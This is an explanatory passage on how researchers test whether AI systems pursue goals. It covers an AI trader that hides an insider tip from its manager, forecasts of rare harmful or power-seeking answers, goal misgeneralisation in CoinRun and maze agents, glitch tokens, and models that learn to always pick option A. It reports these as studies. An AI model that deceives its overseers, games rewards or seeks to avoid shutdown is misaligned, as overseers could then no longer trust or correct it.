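In the main scenario, an AI trader called Alpha buys shares after an illegal tip, and the model must say whether Alpha had inside information. In one version, the manager, Amy, already knows about the tip. If the model conceals the tip to mislead her, it should do so less often in this version. Concealment was less frequent by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, but the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. With negatively framed questions, it shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

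In another experiment, Alpha had the objective of maximising returns, and concealment either protected the gains or forfeited them. A model following that objective should conceal less when concealment costs money. But when questions were framed positively, the objective increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 for Qwen. The objective's label seems to have evoked a type of person who hides things, as well as a reason for hiding them. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did poorly on checks of whether they had taken in the payoffs.

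A third comparison tested whether the models would work out the deceptive tactic themselves. Stating the tactic in the prompt raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving only an objective and circumstances that made concealment useful. Much of the strategy in such experiments may therefore come from whoever writes the prompt.

The argument is convincing as a reply to anyone who infers a secret goal from a lie in a transcript. It is less clear that a goal must originate inside a system to belong to it. People get many of their goals from genes, parents and schools, and we still call those goals their own. If everything learned in training counts as external, no trained system could have goals of its own, whatever it did.

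Several interventions could provide evidence about ownership. Researchers could remove the role, the stated objective and the surrounding software one at a time, and see whether the system still worked towards the same result. Shkolnikov warns that continuing without the software proves nothing, since a model with no objective also keeps writing until it produces a token that ends the text. The result has to stay the same while the prompts and characters change. Researchers could then look for an internal state that represents that result, alter it, and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Steering the toxic persona feature meets part of this test because it changes behaviour from inside the model, but the feature corresponds to a kind of character, not an outcome.

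### Misbehaviour too rare to appear in tests

If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 uses, 1,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it, since 1 − 0.99999^1,000 ≈ 0.01. In ten million uses, we should expect it 100 times. Passing all 1,000 tests is weak evidence against even much more common faults. A model that misbehaves in 0.3% of uses has about a 5% chance of passing them all, and we should expect it to misbehave 30,000 times in ten million uses.

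In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small test by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. A request that the model refuses in every test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They can often calculate the probability of a particular harmful output from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for it to occur.

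They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of requests increases. First they convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and disasters, suggests that among the highest scores the share of requests above ψ often follows a simple rule:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n requests should have a score that about 1 in n exceeds, so they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. Each tenfold increase in n then adds the same amount to ψ, which means that it multiplies −log p by the same factor.

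For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
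| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all combinations of models and sample sizes. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also made the dangerous error of forecasting too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

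The researchers also used 100,000 different sets of instructions to forecast how often an assistant answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Answers to such questions may not match what a model does when it can act.

The forecasts depend on ten measurements. They also assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones, but people who want harmful answers will change their requests until something works. The largest experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test, with far fewer requests than the billions that popular models receive.

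A model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may have that chance of giving a harmful answer to any request, or it may give a harmful answer every time to one request in 100,000. A tester can find out which by rerunning a failed request many times. If the failure almost never recurs, an unlucky random draw explains it. If it recurs every time, something in the request is causing it, and the tester can change the request piece by piece to find the cause and to see whether the model's responses serve a goal.

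## An agent outside the conditions it was trained in

Forecasts of rare misbehaviour assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones. When a system meets situations unlike those in its training, which is called a distribution shift, it may behave in ways that no one could have predicted from the tests. In one case, an agent playing a video game ran past the coin it was trained to collect. In another, a chatbot insulted people who asked it to repeat a username. Researchers now understand both cases fairly well, and only the game-playing agent seems to have been pursuing a goal.

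### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. The level ends if the character hits an obstacle or runs out of time after 1,000 steps.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which a coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent could still get past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

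This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The developers had rewarded the right thing, since only the coin earned points. But in every training level, an agent that simply went right earned the same points as one that sought the coin, so the reward could not favour either behaviour, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

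An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so its success rate alone can wrongly suggest that it wants the coin but often fails to get it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

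Langosco and colleagues, who scored their runs differently, found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not detect the coin. The agent may therefore also have been weakly attracted to the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese somewhere in the upper right-hand part of the maze, and the agents kept relying on its usual location unless that part was quite large.

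### What the agent was steering towards

The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just going right, since the coin had always been beside a wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The training method used two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

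This fits the second reading of "unpredictable goal", a steady goal that the observer has not identified. The agent's behaviour surprised people who thought its goal was to get the coin, but anyone who had guessed that its goal was to go right could have predicted it.

CoinRun is weak evidence that the agent has a goal of going right, because a mechanical rule such as "press right and jump when something is in the way" might describe it just as well. The agent seldom has to go left in order to get further right, so the game offers little opportunity to tell the difference. The maze is better evidence, because getting to a corner often requires moving away from it for a while. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right-hand corner went to that corner in new mazes even when the cheese was elsewhere.

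### Predicting the goal from the training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent learns when several fit its training equally well. They trained each of 108 agents to reach one object in small mazes, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on a second object. Afterwards they put two objects in each maze, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one the agent reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

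An agent's choices between two objects were fairly consistent, even though nothing in the training determined what it should do with two. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. For 89.73% of the pairs they had not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

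They also built a simple simulation of how a few internal variables would change during training, and it predicted the agents' preferences well from their training history alone. This is encouraging, but the features that matter may differ between set-ups. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in that set-up.

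A similar ambiguity arises in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), which trained language models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to favour that position, and the paper describes them as pursuing it. But a model that always picks A doesn't need to adjust its choices to reach an outcome, so a fixed habit explains the behaviour at least as well as a goal does.

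### Usernames that a model could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the other surprise while examining how GPT models represent tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the network receives in place of the text. Near the average of all the embeddings, they kept finding odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", so they asked models to repeat them.

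ChatGPT repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and "TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model replied that it couldn't hear, spelled out unrelated words, or said "You're a jerk." The two researchers tested all 50,257 tokens and found about 140 that produced strange behaviour, now called glitch tokens.

Some replies varied even at temperature zero. One string led to "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the model had no clearly best continuation, so rounding errors determined which of the nearly tied options it produced, as sometimes happens with ordinary prompts.

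The strings come from a mismatch between two stages of building a model. First, a program called a tokenizer scans a large collection of text and gives frequent strings their own tokens. Then developers train the network, often on different text. In the comments on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, LessWrong's copy of the post, readers traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. Its most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their usernames were frequent enough to become tokens. But comments containing only a number are poor training material, so developers had probably filtered them out before training the network.

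Training barely adjusts the embedding of a token that never appears in the input, so when a user types the string for that token, the network receives numbers that mean almost nothing. Training also teaches the model to give the token a very low score, because it is never the right one to write next. A model asked to repeat the string therefore has trouble both recognizing it and writing it.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, confirmed the main part of this explanation. For one open model, they found a strong correlation between measurements of the tokens' embeddings and how often each token had appeared in training. They also looked for tokens that a model almost never repeated, even with prompts designed to elicit repetition. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo 7B share a tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the same data as the tokenizer. It had 10 such tokens among the 993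 most suspicious, while OLMo had 178. In most of the models they examined, such tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

Newer models still have glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a string, " Nameeee", that DeepSeek's models mistook for an emoji or a mathematical expression. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models with glitch tokens. It counts 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's as glitch tokens, but it uses a much broader definition that includes any token a model cannot repeat, spell and count the letters of.

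### Avoiding a name or failing to read it

To some readers, the evasions and insults seemed to show ChatGPT deliberately avoiding certain names. Avoiding them would be a goal, and the varied replies would fit it, since there are many ways to avoid saying a name.

If a model were avoiding a name, it should avoid it however the software splits the name into tokens. Tang and colleagues changed how names are split, though not to test for avoidance. Their method replaces a glitch token with several ordinary tokens that spell the same characters. When asked about the glitch token "fortawesome", one model described a game about building forts. It correctly described a library of icons when a space was added after "fort" or when the token was split up. Across ten models, the method repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens.

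In these models, the name and its meaning stayed the same, but the strange behaviour usually disappeared. Although Rumbelow and Watkins tested different models, this result is strong evidence against avoidance as a general explanation.

A recurring wrong answer, such as the "distribute" that ChatGPT gave reliably over many attempts, need not serve a goal. The test is whether the system changes its actions to reach the same result when its surroundings change. The CoinRun agent did this, finding its way to the right through levels it had never seen. Nobody has identified a result that "distribute", "182" and "You are a banana" all bring about.

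The same test is useful when the cause of a strange reply is unclear. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that the words "see the below", followed by a dash, made Claude produce odd text that looked like other users' prompts. When the writer changed the words to "see the story below", Claude wrote a story. The writer now suspects that Claude was filling in text that seemed to be missing from the prompt, as a base model would. The replies varied with the prompt in a way that fits text completion, so an untrained token is a less likely cause.

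### Wrong goal or lost ability

Langosco and colleagues tried to measure this difference using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. They wrote rules to generate four kinds of path through a grid and calculated how well the agent and device descriptions fitted the paths. As before, lower numbers mean a better fit.

| How the path was generated | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
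|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The method classified the path towards the wrong place as an agent's and the mostly random path as a device's. But the device description fitted the random path practically no better than uniform guessing, which would score 69.3 over 50 moves. The test was also easy, because the paths came from simple rules rather than trained networks. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

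### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied a language model's surroundings and also examined its internal representations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid showing walls, its own position and a goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from completely open to maze-like. The model saw the whole map and made one move at a time.

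The researchers compared each move with the best available ones, which a standard search program can calculate. Like maximum entropy goal-directedness, this method requires choosing a candidate goal in advance, and here they used the goal given in the prompt. The model chose a best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always chose a best move in open grids, but did so only 66.6% of the time in the most maze-like ones.

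They then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, which changed the moves required but not the difficulty. Across 300 pairs of grids, performance did not differ significantly, so the model was not relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at length how keys open doors.

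Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that predicts what each square contains from the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time. Even on the largest grids, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but it was poor at locating walls. Another probe predicted the model's next moves. It got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases before the model had written any reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

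These maps may explain some of the mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the probe's map were accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the probe's map is not a reliable record of what the model had represented. Over all moves, 86.9% were optimal in the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the probe's map. The researchers think this gap is partly because they reduced a blurred location to a single square.

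There is also no proof that the model uses the information the probe reads. The researchers replaced the activity in one layer with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else, and this never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing the activity in all layers at once could change the move, so the information is probably spread across the network.

Arghal and colleagues' main study covers one model on one simple task. They also tried partly hidden grids, where GPT-OSS-20B and even the stronger GPT-5.1 retraced their steps and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. They left these grids out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether the models failed because they lacked the ability or the goal. Since the prompt named the goal, success shows that the model can pursue a goal it is given but doesn't show that it has one of its own.

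### Why more test runs do not help

Suppose a tester runs an agent like the one in CoinRun 1,000 times on the same level, with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent chooses its moves partly at random, so the runs differ, and it gets the coin in 970 of them. The tester can estimate its success rate on this level as 97%, give or take about 1.1 percentage points. This margin comes from sampling noise, and would shrink to about 0.1 points with 100,000 runs.

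Now the tester moves the coin to a high ledge away from the direct route. If the agent seeks the coin, suppose it will still get it 97% of the time. If it only goes right, suppose it will get it 2% of the time. A tester who considers these equally likely should expect success with a probability of

½ × 0.97 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.495

The 1,000 earlier runs don't change the even odds between the two hypotheses. Both predicted a 97% success rate on the old level, so every result there was equally likely under either. For the same reason, even a million more runs on that level wouldn't change the odds.

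A single run on the new level is far more informative. If the agent gets the coin, the odds that it seeks coins become 97 to 2, a probability of about 98%, and the predicted chance that it gets the coin on the next run of that level rises to 95%. If it misses, that chance falls to 5%.

Testing many levels helps only if some of them distinguish between the hypotheses. None of the 100,000 levels used to train the CoinRun agent did. If one level in 1,000 has the coin in a revealing place, a random sample of 1,000 levels still has a 37% chance of containing no such level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) mainly studies shifts in which revealing levels are very rare in training but very common in use.

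The calculation also assumes that the tester has thought of the right hypotheses and has a reason to give them even odds. Brown and Young's work suggests that an agent's training history could provide better odds. Knowing how the agent represents its surroundings would also help, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that predictions based on this knowledge take the agent's goal as given, and two different goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training.

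Glitch tokens are easier to check for in advance, because a vocabulary is a finite list and a tester can try every entry, as Rumbelow and Watkins did. The situations an agent might meet can't be listed this way, so a tester has to work out which goals would fit the training and then build situations in which those goals lead to different actions.
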